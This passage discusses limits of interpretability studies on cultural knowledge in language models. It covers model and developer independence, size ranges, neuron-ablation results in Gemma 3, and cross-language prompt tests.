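With 18 independent draws the limit is 15%, with seven it is 35%, and with three it is 63%, so it matters a great deal whether we count models or developers. The 18 models in the mythology study come from seven developers, since Alibaba makes both Qwen lines. The four architectures in the binding study come from three developers, because Mistral AI made Mistral-7B and developed Nemo with Nvidia. If we count developers, all three could have models with binding heads even if more than half of all families lacked them.

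Even developers are not fully independent, because they train on much of the same English-dominated web text and have settled on similar designs. Researchers also tend to choose popular models with public weights that fit on their hardware, rather than choosing at random.

Shared data and designs push models towards agreement, so a disagreement can be more informative than an agreement. The same method shows that Llama and Gemma differ in how many attention heads they use to read a stated norm. This is enough to reject the idea that every such model relies on about eight heads for this task. The five models that agree with Llama on culture neurons are weaker evidence for a universal rule, because all of them could have inherited the pattern from similar training.

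The range of model sizes is another limit. Most of the models in these experiments have between 7 and 27 billion parameters, and there is little evidence comparing sizes within a family. Yamamoto and colleagues removed about the same fraction of neurons from two sizes of Gemma 3. The 12-billion-parameter model lost 67% of its above-chance accuracy and the 27-billion-parameter model lost 59%. The effects of removing random neurons, the control, also varied more in the larger model. On CulturalBench, its accuracy after random removals had a standard deviation of 7.1 points, compared with 0.3 for the smaller model. Removing the culture neurons lowered the larger model's accuracy from 81% to 70%, but this drop was not statistically significant. Two sizes are too few to show whether cultural knowledge becomes more distributed as models grow.

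Independent researchers mostly can't answer this question for the largest current models. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google don't release the weights of their flagship models, so outsiders can't ablate a head or patch an activation in them. Some large models do have public weights, and outsiders could intervene in those if they could afford the hardware. DeepSeek V3.2 is one example, but Arora and colleagues tested it only through its answers.

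Outsiders can still test predictions about how closed models behave. Chelombitko and colleagues asked each mythology question in five wordings in English and five in a language associated with the culture. The correctness of a model's answers had a correlation of 0.57 between wordings in the same language but only 0.29 between languages. They conclude that the prompt's language affects which parts of its knowledge a model can use. Anyone with access to a closed model could repeat that test, but the answers wouldn't show how many components produced them. Only the developers, and people they give access to the model's internals, can find that out.
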